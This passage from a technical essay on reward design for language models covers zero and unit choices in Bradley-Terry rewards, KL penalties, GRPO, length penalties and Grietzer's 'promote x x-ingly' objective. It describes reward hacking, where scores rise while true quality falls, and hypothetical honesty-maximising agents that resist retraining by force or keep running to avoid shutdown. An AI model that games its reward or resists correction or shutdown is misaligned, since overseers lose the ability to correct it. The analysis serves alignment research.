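*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as selection gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then recover, or rise to a threshold and then decline. In the last case, drawing more samples beyond the threshold makes the responses worse even though their scores keep improving. *Embedded Agency* warned of this sudden failure, and a designer who sees only the scores can't tell where it begins.

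*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the problem to reward models that are accurate only for responses typical of the base model. It subtracts a penalty for atypical responses, weighted by λ, from the reward before choosing the best response. The choice therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. If the reward model's scores doubled, λ would also have to double to keep the same choices.

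## 2017 to 2026: outcome and process rewards in language model training

A reward model's scores also have a zero and a unit, which depend on how people train the model. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, trained a network to predict which of two short clips of a simulated robot or video game a person would prefer. An agent then learned to earn high scores from the network. Developers of language models later adopted the method, asking people to compare two answers to the same prompt.

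### What comparisons leave open

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The usual formula, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

The probability is 50% with a gap of 0, about 73% with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

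The formula uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding 3 to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change how well the scores fit, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores −1 on another.

The unit is less arbitrary, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-scoring answer. But the gap measures how consistently people choose that answer, not how much better it is. If everyone slightly prefers one of two nearly identical answers, the gap between the answers' scores will be large. So a designer can't tell from the unit how much honesty one point of reward should count for.

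A trained network does output a definite number for each answer, so developers usually pick a convenient zero point. Christiano's team shifted and scaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. In 2022 OpenAI shifted the scores for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so that answers written by its human labellers averaged zero.

The choice of zero doesn't affect which option ranks first if the agent maximises the reward alone or adds something to it, but it can if the agent maximises a product, as with the negotiator. The product of a reward and a manner score therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a zero for each prompt. With InstructGPT's zero, many answers worse than the labellers' would have negative rewards, so improving their manner would lower the product.

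### The penalty for leaving the original model

Reward models are unreliable on unusual answers, so developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability after training. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where both the expected reward and the penalty are averages over the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

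π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we rearrange this equation to get r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

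Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies Z and each π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels. The free constant in a reward model therefore has no effect here, even if it differs between prompts. But doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

We can apply the formula to the negotiator, with a β of 4 and the human negotiators from the quantilizer example as the original model.

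| Outcome scores | A: bluff | B: disclose selectively | C: full candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Original scores | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| Plus 10 | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| Doubled | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Halved | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Carey's weighted sum of reward and imitation usually led the agent to take the same action every time. The KL penalty spreads probability over several actions because it also penalizes the agent for concentrating it on one.

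If the reward is a sum u + w·v, each score contributes its own factor:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(u(y)/β)·exp(w·v(y)/β)

When the reward is the sum u + w·v, adding a constant to either score leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged. Halving the outcome scores changes them unless w and β are also halved. If the reward is instead the product u·v, adding c to the outcome scores multiplies each answer's unnormalized probability by exp(c·v(y)/β), which favours answers that score higher on manner when c is positive.

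### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and a grader gives each of them a total reward R. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Multiplying every total reward by 10 and adding 5 leaves the advantages unchanged. The advantages therefore depend on the relative size of the parts of the total reward, but not on its unit or zero.

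Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths question, two correct and two wrong. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for manner, such as how openly it admits uncertainty.

| Answer | Correctness | Manner | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 3 | Product | Product after adding 1 to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
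| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 2.15 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

With a weight of 1, answer 1 is above the mean and answer 3 is below it, so training favours the correct answer over the wrong one. With a weight of 3, these positions are reversed, so training makes a wrong answer more likely and a correct one less likely. Both answers cross the mean at a weight of about 1.43. A designer could pass this point by accident, for example by scoring manner from 0 to 3 and leaving the weight at 1.

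The product puts answer 3 below the mean. But if a grader gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong attempt and still 0 for no attempt, answer 3 rises above the mean and answer 1 stays below it. As with the negotiator, adding 1 to one factor adds the other factor to the product as a separate bonus.

Even with the original scores, the plain product has two side effects. Answer 1 is correct, but its product of 0.2 is below the mean of 0.25, so training makes it less likely. Answers 3 and 4 both get 0, although one scores much higher on manner. If manner means honesty, a model that fails a question gets the same reward whether it admits its doubts or hides them. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the products are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

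When developers combine GRPO with the KL penalty, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient β by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weaker, relative to the original rewards, on prompts whose answers receive similar rewards.

### Standardising each reward separately

A designer can make the sum independent of the parts' units by standardising the parts before adding them. For the four answers, correctness becomes 1, 1, −1 and −1, and manner becomes about −1.15, 0.82, 1.15 and −0.82. The sums are −0.15, 1.82, 0.15 and −1.82. These numbers would be the same if someone scored manner from 0 to 3 or gave every answer an extra point for correctness.

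But the wrong answer 3 now ranks above the correct answer 1. Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and manner about 0.30, so standardising them gives manner an effective weight equal to their ratio, about 1.64 in the original units. Answer 3 overtakes answer 1 when that weight exceeds 1.43. To keep answer 1 above the mean, the designer would have to multiply the standardised manner scores by less than 0.87. Equalising the variances, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed for moral theories, again leaves the designer to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

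The rate also changes from group to group, just as the weight on not lying depended on how common lies were. Correctness counts for more relative to manner when seven of a group's eight answers are correct than when four are.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, use this approach for agents that operate computer programs by clicking and typing. The outcome reward is whether the agent finished the task, and the process reward rates each action. They standardise the outcome rewards across attempts and the process rewards across every step of every attempt, and then add them:

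total advantage = outcome advantage + α × process advantage

Changing the zero or unit of either reward has practically no effect on this total, so α sets the trade-off between the two rewards in standard deviations. The process reward is the product of two ratings, one for the action and one for the subgoal it serves. A fixed table converts each label, such as "partial" or "redundant", into one of six numbers from 0 to 1. The labels mostly just rank the actions and subgoals, and standardising the process reward afterwards doesn't remove the effect of the numbers chosen for the table.

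A method called GDPO also standardises each reward before adding them together. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary GRPO on open-ended writing and chat. On average over four benchmarks, GDPO scored 55.62 and GRPO 54.77 with one base model, and 38.31 and 38.28 with another. These differences are small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of standardising, because GDPO received a separate score for each criterion while GRPO received a single overall score.

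### Rewards based on rank

Replacing scores with ranks removes even more of the arbitrariness. A quantile reward, for example, is the share of a reference model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Like the quantilizer, it stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores.

With the human negotiators as the reference, the quantiles for bluffing, selective disclosure and full candour are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.40 on outcome, and 0.05, 0.60 and 1.00 on honesty. Selective disclosure ranks first under both the sum and the product. If 20% of the negotiators had bluffed, 20% had disclosed selectively and 60% had been fully candid, the quantiles would be 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on outcome and 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 on honesty. Full candour would then rank first under both. The reference model now fixes the zero and unit of each score. A quantile also doesn't show how much better one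 answer is than another, so a small improvement over a common answer can count for more than a large improvement over a rare one.

A judge can also avoid absolute scores by comparing answers from the start. Shen and colleagues had a language model compare every pair of eight answers on each of several criteria, and built the reward from how often each answer won. Models trained this way averaged 63.02 on the four benchmarks, compared with 57.86 when the judge gave each answer an absolute score and the rest of the method stayed the same.

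This gain probably comes more from better judgements than from invariance. In the same experiments GOPO, a method that uses ranked rewards, averaged 53.53 when answers were judged one at a time, slightly less than ordinary GRPO. The main version of the comparisons takes 112 calls to the judge for each group of answers. Another version, which asks for all the criteria at once, takes 28 calls, while scoring each answer once takes 8.

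### Length as a process term

The most detailed case for multiplying rewards comes from work on answer length. Language models that learn by reinforcement often produce longer and longer answers, partly because some reward models favour length and partly because extra reasoning slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. The usual remedy subtracts a length penalty from the reward. In March 2026, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, proposed a method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3, which multiplies instead:

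new reward = R × S, where S = 1 / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄)

Here R is the original reward, ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With an α of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, one half that length keeps 86%, and one twice that length keeps 60%. Length has a meaningful zero, and dividing by the average cancels its unit, so S is the same whether we count words or tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), as long as the ratio of tokens to words is the same in every answer.

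Li and colleagues support the method with two propositions about GRPO. The first concerns the sum R + λ·S. Before we divide by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage is

(R − μ_R) + λ·(S − μ_S)

where μ_R and μ_S are the group averages. An answer that is shorter than the others gains λ·(S − μ_S) whether or not it is any good. Li and colleagues argue that training can therefore raise the reward by shortening answers even when their quality gets worse.

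The second proposition gives the corresponding expression for the product:

R·(S − μ_S) + μ_S·(R − μ_R) − Cov(R, S)

We derive it by writing R·S as R·(S − μ_S) + μ_S·R and subtracting the average product, μ_R·μ_S + Cov(R, S). R multiplies the length term, so a correct answer (R = 1) gets the full benefit of being short and a wrong answer (R = 0) gets none.

The four answers to the maths question illustrate both formulas, with manner as S. For answer 3, which is wrong, the first formula with a weight of 3 gives −0.5 + 3 × 0.35 = 0.55, so its manner lifts it above the mean. The covariance is −0.025, so the second formula gives 0 − 0.275 + 0.025 = −0.25, which puts answer 3 below the mean.

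### The claim about reward scales

According to Li and colleagues, multiplying the outcome and process terms removes the trade-off coefficient λ and works for "arbitrary reward scales". This is true if only the unit of reward changes. Multiplying R by 100 multiplies every product by 100, and GRPO cancels this by dividing by a standard deviation that is also 100 times larger.

It isn't true of the zero. Li and colleagues assume that R and S lie between 0 and 1. The algebra holds without this assumption, but its interpretation depends on a reward of 0 meaning failure. If someone adds c to every reward, the length term becomes

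R·(S − μ_S) + c·(S − μ_S)

The second part is the additive length bonus that the method is meant to avoid, with c in place of λ. When rewards are negative, the effect reverses and training favours longer answers. For example, if two answers both have a reward of −2, the one with half the average length gets −1.72 and the one with twice the average length gets −1.20.

Raw scores from a reward model can be negative and have a free constant for each prompt. Li and colleagues don't multiply these raw scores by S. In their chat experiments they first compare each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

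R = 1 / (1 + exp(−[raw score − reference answer's raw score]))

The subtraction cancels the free constant. The rest of the formula is Bradley and Terry's, so R is the predicted probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. A reward of 0 now means that the answer is certain to lose this comparison. Li and colleagues justify the step as making training more stable, but it also supplies the zero that the product requires.

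The choice of reference answer then affects how much length counts. Suppose α is 0.33 and an answer of average length for the group has a raw score 1 point higher than that of an answer half as long.

| | Better answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Points above a weak reference | 5 | 4 |
| R | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| R × S | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Points above a strong reference | 0 | −1 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.27 |
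| R × S | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Both answers are almost certain to beat the weak reference, so the shorter one ranks first, but the better one ranks first when the reference is strong. The unit of the raw scores matters too, since doubling a gap of 1 point raises R from 0.73 to 0.88.

GR3 still has a trade-off weight, α. Li and colleagues use 0.33 for maths and code but 0.00133 for chat, about 250 times smaller. In the chat setting, doubling an answer's length from the average reduces its reward by only about 0.13%. One possible reason for such a small value is that the model soon learns to beat the reference answers easily, which pushes every R close to 1, so a stronger length penalty would dominate.

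They choose α with a rule. An answer with the highest reward in its group and an average length should not end up below the group's mean:

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ mean of R × S

In a short trial at the start of training, they look for the largest α that satisfies this condition in almost all groups, for instance 99.9%. Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't affect the condition. Adding a positive constant makes it harder to satisfy, which might lead to a smaller α. Choosing α this way offers some protection against a badly chosen zero, but the weight still depends on where the zero is.

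A stricter rule would keep every answer with the highest reward above the mean, but Li and colleagues prove that this is impossible when nearly all the answers earn that reward. Advantages always add up to zero, so if the answers differ only in length, the longest falls below the mean however small α is. Even the rule for average length fails if every answer in the group gets the highest reward. For example, two correct answers with lengths of 0.5 and 1.5 times the average have S values of 0.858 and 0.669, with a mean of 0.764, but an answer of average length would get only 0.752. Li and colleagues therefore leave such groups out of training.

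### What the length experiments found

Li and colleagues tested GR3 on language models with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's results on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on MATH500, an easier set of maths problems. GRPO has no length penalty. The next four rows show models that other researchers trained to reason more briefly.

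| Method | AIME score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4 | 13,213 | 92.1 | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1 | 11,079 | 92.1 | 5,006 |
| LC-R1 | 47.9 | 7,548 | 89.1 | 1,546 |
| Laser | 51.7 | 4,931 | 92.4 | 1,580 |
| AdaptThink | 51.5 | 11,070 | 90.6 | 2,011 |
| DLER | 49.5 | 3,272 | 93.2 | 1,650 |
| GR3 | 60.1 | 7,923 | 94.0 | 1,764 |

GR3 has the highest score on both sets and uses far fewer tokens than GRPO. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.2 before training, with answers averaging 1,171 tokens. GRPO raised the score to 90.6 and the average length to 2,343 tokens, while GR3 raised the score to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, however, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with GR3 (41.6) than with GRPO (42.4), although GR3 used about a third fewer tokens.

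These results show that GR3 works well, but the table is weak evidence that products are better than sums. The four competing models come from separate projects with their own training procedures. Some of their penalties are also equivalent to products. LC-R1, for example, adds a bonus for brevity only if the answer is correct. Li and colleagues prove that when rewards are either 0 or 1, adding λ·P only to the rewards of correct answers is the same as multiplying every reward by 1 + λ·P.

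A more direct test compared GR3's product with sums at several values of λ. Every sum made answers much shorter and performance worse, while performance kept improving with the product. Training collapsed with another additive method, from Kimi k1.5, which also penalises long answers when they are wrong. These results are better evidence for the product, at least for length, which a model can easily reduce without solving anything.

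Li and colleagues also tried to adapt the penalty for correct answers for use in chat, where rewards are continuous, by applying it only to answers whose reward was above a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the model scored lower than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and its answers became too short. They blame the sudden change in reward at the threshold, which the product avoids.

Another comparison shows a danger of standardising the process term. A method called "Efficiently" penalises correct answers according to how many standard deviations their length is from the group's average. After 800 training steps, two versions of it scored 76.0 and 60.5 on MATH500, compared with 87.2 for GRPO and 88.7 for GR3. The version that scored 60.5 used only 1,265 tokens on average.

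Li and colleagues trace the problem to easy questions, whose answers are nearly the same length. If two answers have 100 and 102 tokens, the standard deviation is 1, so the method counts the 2-token gap as 2 standard deviations and penalises the longer answer heavily. GR3 divides by the average length, 101, so S differs by less than 0.004 between them. Range normalisation had the same weakness in the negotiator example, where a tiny gap in honesty could count as much as a large gap in the terms.

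### Gates, bounded factors and small bonuses

Multiplying by a correctness score of 0 or 1 acts as a gate, because the process term counts only if the answer is correct. The gate has a clear zero, but it gives the model no feedback on problems it can't yet solve. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, deal with this by training in two stages. The first stage breaks hard problems into smaller questions and gives credit for each correct answer, provided that all the earlier ones are also correct. The second stage applies the gate. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets

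share of useful steps × Φ × κ

Φ is a product of four penalty factors for routine, redundant, abandoned and mistaken steps. Each factor has the form 1 − λ·(share of such steps) with λ below 1, so none of them can reduce the reward to zero by itself. The reward's last factor, κ, falls slowly as the number of steps grows. A correct answer with no useful steps would still get 0, the same as a wrong answer, because the share of useful steps multiplies the rest of the reward.

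With one set of training problems, average accuracy was 55.80% under GRPO, 65.86% after the first stage and 66.35% after the second. With another, the figures were 53.58%, 62.36% and 64.79%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came in the first stage, before the gated product was used. With the first set of problems, the second stage mainly shortened the reasoning, from an average of 6,948 tokens to 5,815.

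The gate can also be one part of a weighted sum. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to reason about images. Their process term is the share of the model's steps whose results match those in a reference solution. The total reward is

0.10·format + 0.25·correct + 0.75·correct·process·(1 + 0.15·consistent)

where "format", "correct" and "consistent" are each 0 or 1. Without the format and consistency terms, this is Keeney's formula with a k₁ of 0.25 and a k₂ of 0. Correctness is worth something without a good process, and a good process is worth nothing without correctness.

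For the four answers to the maths question, this shorter formula gives 0.40, 0.85, 0 and 0, with a mean of about 0.31. The separate 0.25 for correctness raises answer 1 above the mean, whereas the plain product put it below. *StructReward* reports an average gain of 4.0 percentage points over the models it started from, but its training included other new elements, so we can't attribute the gain to the formula.

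A small additive bonus doesn't need a gate. If correctness is 0 or 1, the process score runs from 0 to 1 and its weight is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a weight of 0.25 for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The bonus depends on the share of the necessary evidence the agent finds. They chose the weight partly by checking, on saved attempts, that it left most of the ranking by answer quality unchanged. This check partly corrects for a change of units, as does the way Turner and colleagues tune λ.

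Without any bonus, the agents averaged 51.25 on seven sets of questions. Adding the bonus raised the average to 52.64, or to 52.82 if evidence counted only after the agent had found everything that evidence depended on. A third version, which standardised the credit for each search separately and added it only to the words of the search query, averaged 54.34. Because this version changed both how the credit was scaled and where it went, the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

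### Sum and product side by side

*MatrixReward* compares rules for combining two sets of weights for the grading criteria, one that a language model assigned in advance and one calculated from the answers. A multiplicative rule averaged 59.98 on the four benchmarks, while three additive rules averaged 61.47 to 62.04. This seems to favour sums, but the comparison doesn't test ways of combining an outcome score with a process score.

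A closer comparison is *Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on questions without an answer key. The model answers a question and its own paraphrase of that question many times. Training then treats as correct the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its frequencies in the two sets, 2·p₀·p₁/(p₀ + p₁). An answer with frequencies of 60% and 10% gets 0.17 and one with 30% in both gets 0.30, so the second is chosen, although the first has the higher sum. Rescaling is not a problem here because both frequencies have the same unit and a meaningful zero.

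The model also earns a reward for the paraphrase and its solution. The multiplicative version is

(1 − w_f·F)·(1 − w_d·D)·correct

where F and D are penalties for a badly formatted response and for unsuitable paraphrasing. The additive version is correct − w_f·F − w_d·D. For correct answers with small penalties, the two are almost equal. On one part of MATH500, both versions reached similar final accuracy, and the product was slightly faster early on. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the sum as inferior because it gives partial credit to wrong answers.

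The similar results are unsurprising if both weights were 0.1, as in most of the experiments. With those weights, and with F and D between 0 and 1, the two rewards for a correct answer differ by at most 0.01. A wrong answer gets 0 under the product and between −0.2 and 0 under the sum, while a correct one gets at least 0.8 under either. The sum could not have ranked a wrong answer above a correct one, so the comparison doesn't test the case where sums are most likely to fail.

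## 2023 to 2026: objectives that promote a quality by acting with that quality

Most of these training rewards measure different things in their outcome and process terms, such as correctness and length. Peli Grietzer's objective in *After Orthogonality* uses the same quality in both. He set out the formula, "promote x x-ingly", in a 2023 forum post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, and expanded on it in the essay, published in The Gradient on 18 February 2026. For example, someone who values peace this way promotes it peacefully.

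The idea draws on Aristotle and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, but Grietzer's main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, often of a different kind. So a mathematician who wants the subject to flourish can prove strong theorems and explain them clearly, which is itself good mathematics and tends to lead to more of it.

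### Why not maximise honesty or ban lying?

Grietzer rejects two simpler ways to make an AI system value a quality. His example is transparency, but the same arguments apply to honesty.

One option is to have the system maximise its honesty over its whole lifetime. Such a system would tell a lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow. It would also have a reason to stop people from retraining it to be less honest, by force if necessary. Grietzer adds a more extreme case, in which an AI's values conflict when it deals with humans, so it kills all humans and replaces them with beings that don't cause the conflict.

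The other option is a rule such as "never lie". Grietzer cites a widespread suspicion that an advanced AI would evade such rules or get rid of them. Such a rule also gives the system no reason to volunteer information or to make sure it is still honest next year. Grietzer wants an agent that tries to be transparent and to stay transparent, but won't deceive anyone now for the sake of greater transparency later.

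He also argues that promoting a quality by means that lack that quality tends to backfire. For example, a democratic government might set up a secret police force to eliminate opponents of democracy, and increase the force's funding whenever it reports finding one. The force may then grow until it distorts the government's own aims. Similarly, the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has argued that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth could end up committing fraud. Each would promote their own theory, and the scientific community would lose its way of finding out who was right.

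### Two bounded terms

Grietzer's formula combines a bounded function f of the current action's x-ness rating, x(a), with a more tightly bounded function g of the aggregate x-ness, X, that the agent expects of its future actions. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a])

where E[X | a] is the expected aggregate if the agent does a. Because of the tighter bound on g, the agent will accept a slightly less honest action if it greatly increases future honesty, but will refuse some large sacrifices of present honesty however much they would help later.

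Present and future honesty are rated on the same scale, so we could add the ratings without choosing a trade-off weight. But the sum would be lifetime honesty, which Grietzer doesn't want the agent to maximise. The functions f and g give present honesty priority, and someone has to decide how large f should be relative to g.

Grietzer gives no numbers, so suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. If one action scores more than 3 points higher than another on present honesty, the other can't make up the difference, because future benefits can add at most 3 points.

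For the negotiator, the values of f are its honesty scores of 2, 6 and 8. Suppose good terms would lead to a job with many more opportunities to deal honestly, so that g is 3 for bluffing, 1.5 for selective disclosure and 0 for full candour. The client's terms now matter only because they affect the agent's future honesty. The table shows the effect of multiplying g by 2 or 4.

| Range of g | A: bluff | B: disclose selectively | C: full candour | Choice |
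|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 8 | C |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | B |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | 8 | A |

With a range of 12, a large enough future benefit can justify any loss of present honesty, so honesty is no longer protected. Only the relative units of the two terms matter in a sum, so the protection depends on the ratio of their ranges, which is 0.3 in the first row and 1.2 in the last.

One advantage of this ratio over range normalisation is that the ranges come from the limits of f and g, so adding a clumsy bluff to the available options doesn't change them. But the designer still has to choose the ratio, because we can't derive the right value from the idea of promoting honesty honestly. Grietzer's description requires only that it be below 1. A ratio of 0.99 would let the agent give up almost all its present honesty, while a ratio of 0.01 would make the future nearly irrelevant.

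The shape of g also matters. Suppose g(X) = 3·X/(X + 20) for totals of zero or more. An agent would give up as much as 0.5 points of present honesty to raise its future total from 10 to 20, but only about 0.03 points to raise it from 1,000 to 2,000, because g is already close to its limit. The 20 is in units of honesty, so anyone who doubles the ratings must also double the 20 to keep the same trade-offs. The cap of 3 doesn't need adjusting, because rescaling the ratings doesn't change g's range.

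Grietzer suggests that a fuller version could include a third term for the honesty of everyone else's future actions. This would fit the slogan better, because the two-term formula counts only the agent's own honesty, but it would weaken the protection unless the designer reduced the other ranges. With ranges of 10, 3 and 3, the agent could give up to 6 points of present honesty, and with ranges of 10, 6 and 6 there would be no protection.

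### A lie today and a lie tomorrow

The formula can lead an agent to disagree with its future self. Suppose the negotiator will be able to choose tomorrow between full candour (8) and a bluff (2), and the bluff would raise the total of its later honesty scores by 20. Today, tomorrow's choice is also in the future, so bluffing would raise the total of future honesty scores by 14 (20 minus the 6 lost tomorrow), and the agent prefers that it bluff. Tomorrow, the agent would lose 6 points of present honesty by bluffing and gain at most 3, so it will refuse.

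The agent might therefore want to commit today to bluffing tomorrow. One way to prevent this is to count arranging a future deception as itself dishonest, which requires the honesty rating to cover plans and commitments as well as statements. Grietzer would presumably agree, since he wants an agent that avoids plotting as well as deception.

Grietzer's wording has a smaller technical problem. He applies the second utility function to the expected aggregate instead of averaging the utilities of the possible aggregates. Suppose one action has a present honesty of 8 and a future total of 0, and another has a present honesty of 6.5 and a future total of 20. With the g above, each is worth 8. Tossing a coin between them gives an average present honesty of 7.25 and an expected future total of 10, so the toss is worth 7.25 + 1 = 8.25, more than either action alone.

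The coin toss ranks above both actions, which violates the independence axiom, as Nash's product did. Averaging the utilities instead makes the coin toss worth 8, the same as each action. The cap of 3 applies in either case, so a designer can satisfy the axiom this way without losing the protection.

### Qualities that promote themselves

Grietzer expects the formula to work only for qualities that meet what he calls the material efficacy condition. For mathematics, this means that the most excellent mathematical work usually does about as much as any other mathematical action to bring about more excellent mathematics, though non-mathematical actions might do even more. Grietzer says the condition holds only in ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division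 would help mathematics enormously without being excellent mathematics.

For a virtue such as kindness or honesty, the condition is that following the two-term formula is usually competitive with simply maximising the total. For kindness, this holds if the agent can almost always find an action that is very kind and also does a lot to promote kindness, even if the kindest action isn't the one that does most for future kindness.

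The 2023 post uses two ways of becoming a great actor to illustrate how a quality can sustain itself. One is to become President of the United States and then use the fame to attract the best directors. The other is to start in a regional theatre, act well and get invited to work with better and better directors. The second route works because good acting builds skills and a reputation that lead to more good acting, even though this skill and reputation are less useful for other purposes than a president's powers.

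If honesty meets the condition, the exact ratio of the ranges matters less. Suppose full candour earns the negotiator a reputation that brings it the most opportunities for honest dealing, so the values of g are 0 for bluffing, 1.5 for selective disclosure and 3 for full candour. The totals are 2, 7.5 and 11. Multiplying g by 4 makes the totals 2, 12 and 20, and the negotiator still chooses full candour. When both terms favour the same action, any positive weights lead to the same choice.

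But the protection is meant for cases where the two terms conflict, and when they do, the choice depends on the ratio. A designer who relied on the condition without setting the ratio would discover its value only when an agent had a strong reason to deceive someone.

### Adding up future honesty

The formula also requires aggregating the agent's future x-ness. In an appendix on training, Grietzer treats the aggregate as a bounded function of a sum. Sums cause trouble when the number of future actions can vary, a problem his essay doesn't address.

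Suppose one choice leads to ten future actions with honesty ratings of 0.6 each, and another leads to twenty with ratings of 0.4 each. Now suppose someone moves the zero of the scale by subtracting 0.5 from every rating.

| | Ten actions | Twenty actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Total after subtracting 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average after subtracting 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

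The twenty actions have the larger total on the original scale, but the ten actions have the larger total on the new one. The order reverses once we subtract more than 0.2 from each rating. Subtracting 0.5 takes 10 points from the total for the twenty actions and 5 from the total for the ten, just as a constant reward per step in reinforcement learning changes the total more for longer episodes.

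A sum therefore needs a meaningful zero. As with the agent in the maze, positive ratings would give the agent a reason to keep running, and negative ones a reason to stop. So the choice of zero could affect whether the agent resists being switched off, which is one of the dangers the proposal is supposed to reduce. The tight bound on g limits how much present honesty the agent would give up to keep running, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

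One option is to rate silence as zero, honest statements as positive and lies as negative. But whether silence is neutral depends on the situation. A negotiator who keeps quiet about a serious defect in the goods may be less honest than one who makes a slightly misleading remark about the weather.

Comparing averages doesn't require a meaningful zero. In the table, the ten actions have the higher average on both scales. But averages ignore the number of actions, so one perfectly honest statement followed by years of silence would score higher than a thousand statements rated 0.99. Adding up the ratings of a fixed number of future actions, such as the next hundred, also removes the effect of the zero. But if the agent might stop before the hundredth, someone has to choose a rating for the missing actions, which amounts to choosing a zero again.

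Sums also depend on what counts as one action. If we count each of the ten actions as two actions with the same rating, their total rises from 6 to 12 and exceeds the total of 8 for the twenty actions. Grietzer also allows the ratings to apply to "computations", which would make the counting even harder.

Grietzer does limit the use of aggregates. In his view, a quantity such as overall philosophical excellence quickly loses its meaning outside the practice of philosophy. For example, if Aristotle's work is among the greatest in philosophy, should we fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce it? Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher doesn't need to answer them. At most, she needs to compare the ways philosophy might develop after her own work.

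This is a reasonable answer to the question about separate civilisations, but it doesn't help with the ten and twenty actions, because these are two possible futures of the same agent and the formula requires the agent to compare them.

### Is the formula circular?

One commenter on the 2023 post called the idea "meaningless, or tautological" and asked for a formal definition. Grietzer replied by repeating the two-term formula and the requirement that x promote itself. The commenter wanted a definition based on axioms or measurable quantities, and thought more elaborate sentences couldn't prevent circular arguments or an infinite regress.

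The formula isn't circular if we already have a numerical honesty rating for each possible action, because we can then work out what the agent should do, as in the negotiator's table. The objection is stronger when applied to the ratings, because the formula doesn't help us decide how honest an action is.

Grietzer suggests starting with a reward model, most likely based on a language model, that rates actions for x-ness. Developers would train an agent on these ratings, build a new reward model from the trained agent, and repeat as long as human experts judged that each new model captured the concept better. This could improve the ratings, but a new reward model may have a different zero and unit, so developers would have to check f and g again after each round.

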